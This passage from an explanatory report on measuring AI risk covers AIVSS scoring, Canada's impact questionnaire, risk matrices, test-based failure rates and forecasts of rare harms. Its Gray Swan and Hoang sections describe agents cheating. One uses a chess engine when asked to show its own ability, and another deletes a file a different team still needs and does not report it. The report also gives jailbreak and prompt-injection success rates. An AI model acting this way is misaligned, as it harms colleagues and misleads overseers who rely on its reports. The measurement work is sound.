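The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.50 if nobody knows of an exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The severity bands are the same as in CVSS. Medium starts at 4.0, High at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0.

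The goal-manipulation example has a factor sum of 6.5, a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation:

- Gap between the base and 10: 10 − 2.1 = 7.9
- Uplift: 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98
- Score: (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1 (High)

With the multiplier for an unreported exploit, the uplift is only 2.57 and the score is 4.7 (Medium).

Now suppose a customer can persuade the refund assistant to pay a refund that is not due. The attack works over the internet, is easy, needs an ordinary customer account and does limited damage to integrity. One of OWASP's other examples has the same answers and a base score of 5.3. If someone has shown that the attack works, the uplift is 4.7 × 0.45 × 0.97 = 2.05, and the score is 7.4 (High).

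The retailer could require staff to approve every refund. Autonomy then falls from 1 to 0, and the score falls to 6.9 (Medium). Alternatively, an assessor could leave autonomy at 1 and count staff approval as a strong mitigation, which gives 4.9. Counting it in both places gives 4.6. The formulas don't prevent this double counting, so the retailer should record where it counted each safeguard.

### How the defaults affect the scores

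OWASP's ten examples all use the default threat multiplier (0.97) and mitigation factor (1.00). The last two columns of this table use the same formulas, but each changes one default.

| Example | CVSS base | Factor sum | Published score | If no exploit is known | If mitigation is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 9.2 | 6.5 |
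| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 6.7 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 8.4 | 6.2 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

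The CVSS base scores run from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four bands. The published AIVSS scores run only from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven of the ten are Critical. A team deciding what to fix first would learn less from the AIVSS bands than from CVSS alone.

This compression comes from the formula. With a factor sum of 6.5 and a multiplier of 0.97, the score before mitigation is 6.3 + 0.37 × base. Even a trivial flaw gets at least 6.3, and any flaw with a base of 1.8 or more is High. For the refund assistant, with a factor sum of 4.5, the minimum is about 4.4. OWASP wrote the examples to illustrate serious risks in capable agents, and an ordinary company's list of flaws would probably be more varied.

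The formula also affects OWASP's advice on repairs. When the uplift is much larger than the base, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, because patching the flaw alone won't reduce the score much. In the goal-manipulation example, cutting the base from 2.1 to 1.0 only lowers the score from 7.1 to 6.7. Removing the assistant's long-term memory and its ability to change its own goals instead lowers it to 5.5. Restricting the agent may well be the better remedy, since persuasive messages are hard to patch against. But the formula gives 6.3 in this example even for a base of zero, so a small fall in the score doesn't show that a repair did little good.

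OWASP gives two reasons for treating a published exploit as almost equivalent to an active attack. Many attacks on agents are written in ordinary language, so attackers can repeat them without adapting or compiling code. They can also use AI to turn a description of a flaw into a working exploit. These are good reasons for the 0.97, but they don't justify assuming that an exploit exists when nobody has found one. For unreported exploits, OWASP suggested a value of 0.91 in v0.5 and now uses 0.50. Under the new formula, goal manipulation scores 4.7 with the current value and would score 6.8 with the earlier one.

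The mitigation factor has an even larger effect. It multiplies the CVSS base as well as the uplift, so a score can fall below the base, even though OWASP describes the base as a "risk floor". Strong mitigation takes the tool-misuse example from 9.9 to 6.6, below its base of 9.4. The maximum score with strong mitigation is 6.7 (10 × 0.67), so no flaw with strong mitigation can be High or Critical. With partial mitigation the maximum is 8.3, so no flaw can be Critical.

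OWASP assumes no mitigation by default because safeguards for agents are often incomplete, easy to bypass or untested. To count as strong, a safeguard must have passed validation and work reliably under real conditions. OWASP set the lower limit at 0.67 because it thinks no safeguard can fully remove the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. It describes the figure as provisional, agreed by consensus until organisations report how well their safeguards work. This unpredictability is a reason to have some limit, but it doesn't explain why a strong safeguard should take a third off the score for every kind of flaw. If the factor applied only to the uplift, the score could not fall below the base, but effective safeguards would barely lower the score. Tool misuse, for example, would fall only from 9.9 to 9.8.

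A new version of the rubric can also change scores. In v0.5, OWASP averaged the CVSS base and the factor sum, then applied the threat multiplier, because it wanted a simple formula that gave equal weight to the flaw and the agent. As a result, tool misuse scored 8.7, below its base of 9.4, so adding a powerful agent made the flaw look less severe. The new formula fixes this. In the new version, access control violation also rose from 7.6 to 9.7 and cascading failures from 7.1 to 9.4, with the same base scores. OWASP raised their factor sums slightly, but with the old sums the new formula would still give 9.6 and 9.2.

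Some researchers still use the old formula. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, applied it in August, five months after v0.8 came out. In one calculation with a base of 8.9, it got a score of 6.3, which implies a factor sum of 4.0. Under v0.8 the same inputs give 9.3, which moves the flaw from Medium to Critical. Anyone who publishes an AIVSS score should also give the version and the inputs.

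### Arithmetic on ranks

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are not interval data and tells assessors not to average them across flaws. It also tells them to treat two scores in the same band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equivalent, but to act on a difference that crosses a band boundary, such as that between 6.8 and 7.2.

The AIVSS formula does the kind of arithmetic this warning rules out. Its factor levels are ranks, since nobody has shown that going from no autonomy to partial autonomy adds as much risk as going from partial to full. AIVSS adds these ranks as if every step were equal, then multiplies the total by the gap between a CVSS score and the maximum score. The CVSS score is itself built from an expert ranking.

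Scoring the middle level as 0.5 can determine which of two agents is rated riskier. Suppose agent A fully has five characteristics and lacks the other five, while agent B partly has nine and lacks one. Both have a flaw with a base score of 5.3 and a threat multiplier of 0.97.

| Value given to "limited" | Agent A | Agent B | Riskier agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.6 | 7.4 | A |
| 0.6 | 7.6 | 7.8 | B |

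The order of the levels is the same in both rows.

Equal weights are another assumption. The formula counts an agent's use of plain language as heavily as its ability to rewrite its own tools. OWASP lists the factors that matter most for each risk, such as autonomy, tools and language for tool misuse, but the formula doesn't use this list. In v0.5, OWASP said it wanted to avoid complex and opaque weightings, which is reasonable when nobody has the data to estimate weights.

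FIRST's method for CVSS 4.0 relies less on this kind of arithmetic, because its experts compared whole combinations of answers. OWASP could similarly ask experts to rank descriptions of complete agents with particular flaws, though this would take more work and the experts would have to repeat it as agents change. OWASP is also working on a decision-tree method, based on one for software flaws, that leads from answers to an action without adding points.

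The choice of rubric can also change the result, so a label of Critical means little unless the reader knows which rubric produced it. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) scored the same threats to systems built on language models with CVSS 3.1 and with an older OWASP risk-rating method. Six of the threats were Critical under the OWASP method and none under CVSS. The OWASP method includes factors that CVSS lacks, such as the size of the reward an attacker could expect, and it rates impact from 0 to 9, where CVSS has three levels.

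### Canada's questionnaire for government systems

Canada uses a rubric, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, to decide what its federal departments must do before they automate a decision. Departments must complete it for systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current version, from October 2025, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75.

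| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

If a department earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, it deducts 15 percent from its risk points. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels applies. The requirements in the table below come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it stood in April 2024.

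| Impact level | Share of maximum points | Peer review | Human involvement | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or none | 0–25% | None | System may decide alone | No special approval |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | System may decide alone | No special approval |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | Head of the department |
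| IV: very high | 76–100% | Normally at least two experts | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The impact level has fixed consequences, unlike an AIVSS score. To move to a lower level, a department has to complete a new assessment with updated information about the project, because carrying out the measures its current level requires is not enough. Departments fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, then publish the final results.

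The deduction creates a sharp threshold. Suppose a system has 95 risk points, or 56 percent of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. It stays there with 59 of the 75 mitigation points. One more point brings its mitigation score to 80 percent, which triggers the deduction and lowers its risk score to 80.75, or 48 percent. The system then moves to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. A gradual deduction would reduce the incentive to look for that one point.

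Adding points across areas also lets low scores in one area offset high scores in another. The questions about impact and the decision itself are together worth 60 points, or 36 percent of the total. A system with the worst possible answers to these questions and no points elsewhere would be at Level II and could make decisions without a person. Such a system is unlikely, since one that can seriously harm people usually earns points for its data and design too. Still, the designers could prevent this outcome by setting a minimum level for any system with a severe and irreversible impact, whatever its total.

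AIVSS and the Canadian questionnaire treat missing information in opposite ways, since an unknown answer in the Canadian one gets the lowest score available.

Publishing an assessment makes its scoring easier to check. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for example, covers a machine-learning project to reduce the work of recalculating Employment Insurance benefits. The document shows points beside the answers. The department answered that the project was already at the implementation stage, which added 0 points. A reader who disagrees with the result can find the answer they dispute.

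The department used version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, so its score isn't directly comparable with one from the current version. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an earlier official description, listed only 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. When the questions change, a system can move to a different level even if its risk hasn't changed.

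### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Many organisations use a simpler rubric, the risk matrix, which is a table with probability levels along one side, severity levels along the other, and a rating such as Low or High in each cell. Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of these tables in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and argued that they can give a higher rating to a smaller risk. He also found little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions.

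Suppose the retailer uses a matrix with two levels for probability and two for loss. A probability of 50 percent a year or more counts as high, as does a loss of $500,000 or more on a scale that ends at $1 million. A risk is High if both are high, Medium if only one is, and Low if neither is.

| Risk | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | $450,000 | $202,500 | Low |
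| B | 60% | $100,000 | $60,000 | Medium |

The matrix ranks B above A, although A's expected loss is more than three times B's. B gets the higher rating because its probability is just over the boundary, while A is just below both boundaries.

The same problem occurs wherever two neighbouring cells have different ratings. If the boundary is at 50 percent, a risk with a 51 percent probability and a loss near the bottom of its cell gets a higher rating than one with a 49 percent probability and a loss near the top of its cell, even though the second has the higher expected loss. Adding rows and columns shrinks the cells but cannot remove these errors, because risks with equal expected loss lie along a curve and the cells have straight edges.

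This small matrix is certain to rank two risks correctly only when one is High and the other is Low. Every High risk has an expected loss of at least $250,000, and every Low risk has less than that. If probabilities and losses are independent and spread evenly over their ranges, a quarter of risks are High and a quarter are Low. The chance that a random pair contains one of each is 2 × ¼ × ¼, or one in eight. For other pairs, the matrix either rates both risks the same or may rank them in the wrong order.

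The results are worse when more severe harms are also less probable. Suppose that each extra $10,000 of loss goes with a probability one percentage point lower:

| Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | $100,000 | $65,000 | Medium |
| 40% | $350,000 | $140,000 | Low |
| 10% | $650,000 | $65,000 | Medium |

For risks that follow this pattern, from a 75 percent chance of almost no loss to almost no chance of losing $750,000, no Medium risk has a higher expected loss than any Low risk, so the retailer would do better by tossing a coin. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, explains that such a negative correlation can make a matrix "worse than useless". The pattern is realistic for AI systems, which may make many cheap mistakes, such as wrong refunds, and a few expensive ones, such as disclosures of private data.

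Cox assumes that risks should be ranked by expected loss, which someone who cares more about catastrophes could reject. But the matrix's ranking in the first example would still be wrong, because A is worse than B on both severity and expected loss.

Like matrices, AIVSS and the Canadian questionnaire turn several judgments into a few bands. Their errors are harder to detect than those of matrices, because neither produces a probability or an expected loss to compare with the rating.

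### When a rubric is still worth using

Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner who defends risk matrices against Cox's criticisms, accepts that they have many limitations and can mislead when their users are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. The case for rubrics is mainly practical. They require few resources, they make assessors ask the same questions about every system, and they can be used before any data exist.

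Anyone can recalculate the score from the assessor's answers, which helps when part of the assessment is automatic. In *SkillVetBench*, a language model chooses an answer to each CVSS question and gives its reasons, and ordinary software calculates the score from those answers. A person can check each choice separately. Two assessors may choose different answers, so a repeatable calculation does not make the judgments reliable.

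Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) notes that simple models which add up scores can outperform intuition, provided that people have checked the models' predictions against what happened. It adds that many common scoring methods in risk analysis have not been checked this way. AIVSS is still at an early stage of such checking, since OWASP plans to calibrate its mitigation factor as organisations report their experience.

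A rubric is therefore best used to decide what to examine next. OWASP suggests something similar, in which a committee combines AIVSS scores with its own judgment to decide how much review and testing an agent needs before release. Releasing an agent because it scored 6.9 would be much harder to defend, since rating one factor at a different level would have made the score 7.1.

The refund assistant's score of 7.4 is a good reason to test whether customers can talk the assistant into paying refunds, and the factor scores suggest that staff approval is worth considering. The retailer can't use the 7.4 to work out how much money to set aside, because the score would be the same with a thousand conversations a year or a million, and with 4 wrong refunds flagged in the test or 400.

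## Turning test results into a rate of harm

Unlike a rubric, test results can give the retailer a failure rate, which it can then turn into a number of wrong refunds and a cost. The calculation has six steps:

1. Choose test cases that represent how people will use the system.
2. Run the cases, more than once each if the budget allows, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently.
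3. Judge which outputs count as failures.
4. Estimate the failure rate, with an interval, and correct it for the judge's mistakes.
5. Multiply the rate by exposure and by the cost of each failure.
6. Convert the result to a grade, if anyone needs one.

### Test cases that represent use

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan et al., 2025) defines the failure rate of a robot or self-driving car as an average over the scenarios it meets in use, with unsafe scenarios scored 1 and safe ones 0. Common scenarios count for more in this average than rare ones, so a test with the wrong mix of scenarios gives the wrong rate even if the judge makes no mistakes. According to the paper, simulated tests may underestimate risk when the simulation differs from real conditions.

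Suppose the retailer based its 3,000 test conversations on a random sample of past customer chats. It can then use the 1.5 percent directly. But if half of the test conversations had been attempted frauds, the retailer would need to reweight the results. Say the frauds produced 42 of the 45 flags, and only 2 percent of real conversations are attempted frauds. The flagged rate is then 2.8 percent for frauds and 0.2 percent for everything else, and the rate in real use is

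0.02 × 2.8% + 0.98 × 0.2% = 0.25%

This is a sixth of the unweighted figure.

A random sample of past chats can still be misleading if customers change their behaviour in response to the assistant. He and colleagues separate conditions that don't depend on the system, such as the weather, from people who try to defeat its safeguards. For these people, they suggest evaluating the reasonable worst case. A customer who finds a sentence that reliably produces refunds will probably use it again and may tell others, so the retailer should report the rate for attempted frauds separately.

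### Repeated trials and clustering

Running one prompt many times shows how consistently a system fails on that prompt, but shows little about how often it fails on others. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, gave an OpenAI model, Astra, a chess game as a test of "your ability". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a definition of ability as the model's own thinking, Astra used the engine in none of five attempts. The result depended on the wording, so the first 20 runs aren't 20 independent pieces of evidence that the model nearly always cheats at chess. Hoang also argues that "your ability" could reasonably include available tools, in which case the original runs weren't clearly cheating, so assessors need to define what counts as a failure before they calculate a rate.

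For a failure rate *p* in *n* independent trials, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If 45 of 3,000 conversations are flagged, the rate is 1.5 percent and the standard error is 0.22 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the rate, from 1.1 to 1.9 percent.

Now suppose that the 3,000 conversations were really 300 prompts with ten runs each. A clustered standard error treats each prompt as one unit. The assessor calculates a failure rate for each prompt and measures how much those rates vary:

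clustered standard error = √( Σ(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)² ÷ (*k*(*k* − 1)) )

Here *pᵢ* is the failure rate for prompt *i*, *p̄* is the average of those rates, and *k* is the number of prompts, in this case 300. The result depends on how the flags are spread:

| Where the 45 flags occur | Clustered standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 45 prompts, each flagged in one of ten runs | 0.21 points | 1.1% to 1.9% |
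| Four prompts flagged in every run, one flagged in five | 0.68 points | 0.2% to 2.8% |

If five prompts produce all the flags, the 3,000 conversations contain about as much information as 320 independent ones. Even the wider interval is rough in that case, because it depends on so few prompts. The same problem arises when an assessor writes many prompts from one template, so the template should be the unit of analysis. With a fixed budget, the retailer would usually estimate the overall rate better from 3,000 different prompts than from 300 prompts run ten times each, although repeated runs show which prompts fail reliably.

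Many published evaluations give no interval. Wilson and colleagues found that evaluations of hiring tools' fairness gave no estimate of variability 75 percent of the time.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The 45 flags are a mixture of wrong refunds that the judge caught and harmless conversations that it flagged by mistake. The judge's detection rate is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. So

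flagged rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Rearranging this gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose the retailer's judge detects 90 percent of wrong refunds and has a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The corrected rate is (0.015 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01), or 0.56 percent. With a million conversations a year, that is about 5,600 wrong refunds, costing about $225,000. The raw count implied 15,000 wrong refunds and a cost of $600,000. About 30 of the 45 flags were probably false alarms.

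The correction reverses the earlier comparison with the retailer's staff, who paid wrong refunds in 1 percent of conversations. The assistant had appeared to add 5,000 wrong refunds a year, but after the correction it avoids about 4,400. Before relying on this result, the retailer should check just as carefully how it arrived at the staff's 1 percent.

The corrected rate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. The table keeps detection at 90 percent.

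| False-positive rate | Corrected failure rate | Wrong refunds per year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.67% | 16,700 | $667,000 |
| 0.5% | 1.12% | 11,200 | $447,000 |
| 1.0% | 0.56% | 5,600 | $225,000 |
| 1.4% | 0.11% | 1,100 | $45,000 |
| 1.5% | 0% | 0 | $0 |

If the false-positive rate is above 1.5 percent, the formula gives a negative rate, which means that the judge's assumed error rates don't fit the test results or that the test produced few flags by chance. The detection rate matters much less than the false-positive rate because nearly all conversations are harmless, so even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms. If the judge caught only 70 percent of wrong refunds, the corrected rate would rise from 0.56 to 0.72 percent.

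Measuring the false-positive rate precisely enough takes a lot of work. If people check 1,000 harmless conversations and find that the judge flagged 10, the 95 percent interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 0.4 to 1.6 percent, which covers almost the whole table.

Having people read all 45 flagged conversations is easier. If they confirm 15, the confirmed rate is 0.5 percent, and dividing by the 90 percent detection rate gives 0.56 percent again. NIST, the US standards agency, took a similar approach to finding cheating in AI agents' test records. People reviewed every reported case of successful cheating, but NIST cautions that its tool may have missed others, so its figures show what the tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. The detection rate is still hard to estimate, because finding a few missed failures among thousands of unflagged conversations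 means reading a great many of them.

The assessor can sometimes avoid using a judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) argues that both human inspection and language-model judges can be unreliable at spotting cheating by agents, and builds opportunities to cheat into coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes them. The retailer could do the same by creating test customers whose orders do or don't qualify for a refund, then comparing the assistant's payments with the list of orders that qualify. This would work less well for disclosures, since an assistant can reveal private information in a paraphrase.

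Even if the retailer knew the judge's error rates exactly and all 3,000 conversations were independent, the 95 percent interval for the corrected rate would run from about 0.07 to 1.05 percent, or $29,000 to $420,000 a year. Suppose the retailer grades losses above $250,000 as High. The raw count puts the loss above that threshold and the corrected estimate puts it below, but the interval extends to both sides. A manager who sees only the grade would not know how close the decision was.

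### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker publishes AI models' failure rates on 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the checks on a task while defeating the task's purpose. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

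Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. These are some of the results for the 20 models:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
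| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The range is far too wide to be due to chance. Smaller differences are less certain, because five runs of one variant are not independent tests. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon may not be large.

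The average also gives every scenario the same weight. A model would score 0.8 percent if it cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. A company whose agents mostly do that one task would face a rate close to 20 percent. Deleting a colleague's file also counts the same as a harmless shortcut. To turn these rates into expected harm, a buyer would need to weight each scenario by how often its agents do that task and each failure by how much harm it does. Rankings can differ on other hazards. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads.

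According to the tracker, one attempt at chemical misuse has a 1.4 percent chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and a 5.7 percent chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would have a 25 percent chance of at least one success against Astra and a 69 percent chance against Neon. But real attackers learn from their failures, and some are much more skilled than others. In Gray Swan's Arena, where members of the public compete to break models' safeguards, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts. About 2.8 percent of the attempts succeeded, but only 1,179 participants had any success. An average rate per attempt may therefore greatly underestimate the risk from a skilled attacker.

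Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in models' training data. It pays for the public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### What a relative grade hides

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, converts failure rates into grades. Version 1.0 of its AILuminate safety benchmark covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, defamation and unqualified medical or financial advice. It has over 24,000 prompts for each language, about half of them public for practice and half private for the official test. The system being tested gives one reply to each prompt, and a group of evaluator models flags the replies that break the benchmark's rules.

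The grade mostly depends on a comparison with a reference system. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, this reference combines the results of the two safest downloadable models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

| Grade | Share of replies that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference system's share |
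| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times |
| Poor | More than 3 times |

The published English results for version 1.0 cover 15 systems from 2024. Four were rated Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor, and none was rated Excellent. Mistral Large was rated Fair by itself and Good with a filter on its outputs.

Only Excellent has a fixed meaning. The other grades can stay the same while the risk changes, or change while the risk stays the same. Suppose the reference system and another system both break the rules in 2 percent of replies:

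| What happens next | Reference | System | Ratio | System's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 2% | 1.0 | Good |
| Both improve | 1% | 1% | 1.0 | Good |
| Both worsen | 4% | 4% | 1.0 | Good |
| Only the reference improves | 1% | 2% | 2.0 | Fair |
| Only the reference worsens | 5% | 2% | 0.4 | Very Good |

If every system started giving twice as many harmful replies, no system's MLCommons grade would fall. MLCommons acknowledges that a good grade indicates low risk relative to accessible models, not an absence of risk. The grade helps a buyer choose among the available systems, but a regulator who wants to know whether chatbots are getting safer needs the underlying rates or a reference system that never changes.

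The ratio cancels out errors that multiply every system's violation rate equally, as when artificial prompts cause twice as many violations as real ones, but it doesn't cancel out false positives. Suppose the reference system's true rate is 1 percent and another system's is 0.2 percent, which should be graded Very Good. If the evaluator models caught every violation but also flagged 1 percent of harmless replies, the flagged rates would be about 2.0 and 1.2 percent. The ratio would rise from 0.2 to 0.6, and the grade would fall to Good. No system could reach Excellent with such evaluators, since even a system with no violations would appear to fail 1 percent of the time. MLCommons lists evaluator errors among the sources of "substantial uncertainty" in the benchmark.

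### Forecasting failures too rare for the test

The judge flagged no disclosures of private data in the retailer's 3,000 test conversations. The retailer can still put an upper limit on the rate, as the section on uncertainty explains, but a million conversations could include failures too rare to appear in the test.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks by measuring how close each test prompt comes to causing a failure. A prompt that gets a safe reply once may get an unsafe one if someone repeats it a thousand times. They call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, *p*. Their method has four steps:

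1. Estimate *p* for each test prompt, by sampling many replies or by using the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts, such as the worst one in a million, and convert the score back to a probability.

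The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The line means that −log *p* for the worst prompt shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

Suppose that, in a test with 1,000 prompts, the worst one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01 percent and the worst one in 1,000 has 0.1 percent. In base-10 logarithms, −log *p* falls from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. (This simplified example uses two points where the full method fits ten.) If the pattern continues, the forecast is:

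| Rarity of the prompt | −log₁₀ *p* | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 100 (measured) | 4.00 | 0.01% |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 3.00 | 0.1% |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| Worst 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.27 | 5.4% |

A test that sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 prompts would most likely show no failures. But among a million prompts, about 10,000 would have a failure probability of at least 0.01 percent, 1,000 of those at least 0.1 percent, and so on. Adding these up gives at least 2.5 expected failures and a more than 90 percent chance of at least one. The worst prompt accounts for only about 0.05 of the expected failures. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the overall risk can be high even when no single prompt has a high elicitation probability.

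The method was tested mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, with Claude models from 2024. Forecasts from 900 prompts of the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all test sizes in the main misuse experiment, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts instead of only the most dangerous ones. A retailer could use forecasts this accurate to judge whether to expect one disclosure a year or a thousand, but not to set a precise budget.

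Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. A disclosure can take many forms, so the retailer would have to sample replies, and measuring a probability of 0.01 percent takes tens of thousands of replies to a single prompt. In a smaller experiment that sampled 100 to 500 replies per prompt, forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but the experiment covered only cases where unsafe replies were common enough to appear in the samples. The method also needs a very accurate judge, because one that wrongly flags 1 percent of replies would make a prompt with a true probability of 0.01 percent look about a hundred times more dangerous than it is.

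The forecast assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts and differ only in number. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the kinds of prompts change. They note that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may use it in new settings. They suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as real prompts arrive. For the retailer, a forecast based on ordinary customers' questions could be badly wrong about a fraudster who spends a week trying to extract other people's addresses. Someone must also specify the unwanted behaviour in advance, so the method cannot forecast kinds of failure that nobody has thought to look for.

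## Modelling the steps from capability to harm

Tests can measure how often an AI system gives dangerous help, but the harm also depends on who asks for that help, what they do with it and how well their targets defend themselves. Some of these harms have rarely or never happened, so assessors estimate them with a scenario model, as the Reactor Safety Study did for core melts.

SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published in December 2025, describes a method of this kind for AI. The method is meant to produce estimates that a regulator can compare with a limit, such as the chance that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion. The US Federal Aviation Administration already sets such a limit for aircraft, requiring that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours.

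SaferAI's method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Split each scenario into factors that people can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor without AI, as a baseline.
4. Choose benchmarks that measure the relevant AI capabilities.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change at different levels of benchmark performance.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for yearly harm.

### Scenarios, factors and the baseline

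A scenario specifies an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Even short lists of each give 560 combinations for cyberattacks, so SaferAI keeps only those that are plausible, have precedents and seem likely to change with AI. For example, it leaves out amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets.

Each scenario then has four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

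AI can affect these factors by, for example, attracting new attackers who rarely succeed or letting experienced ones try more often. The chance of success is usually the most complicated factor, so SaferAI splits it into the steps an attacker has to complete.

Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark, and they show where a safeguard would help most. But a list of steps can leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a broader estimate. Experts may also imagine different routes at each step, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen. SaferAI therefore does not divide a step further if there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

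A specialist reviews the baseline estimates. SaferAI tested this review by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. For example, when SaferAI changed a step's chance of success from 90 to 25 percent, the reviewer replied that the step would not be a significant obstacle. This result is mildly reassuring, but the test involved only one reviewer, who knew that some of the values might be false.

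### From benchmark results to expert estimates

Nobody has data on how a particular AI system changes the number of criminals who attempt an attack, so SaferAI uses benchmark results as indirect evidence. It ranks a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picks about five. For each one, it asks experts what the factor would be if that were the hardest task an AI system could do reliably, meaning more than nine times out of ten.

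The experts' answers give a few points on a curve relating benchmark performance to the factor, and the assessor interpolates between them. When a developer releases a new system, the assessor can use its benchmark score to update the risk estimate without consulting the experts again. This method assumes that AI systems master tasks in roughly the same order, which they don't always do.

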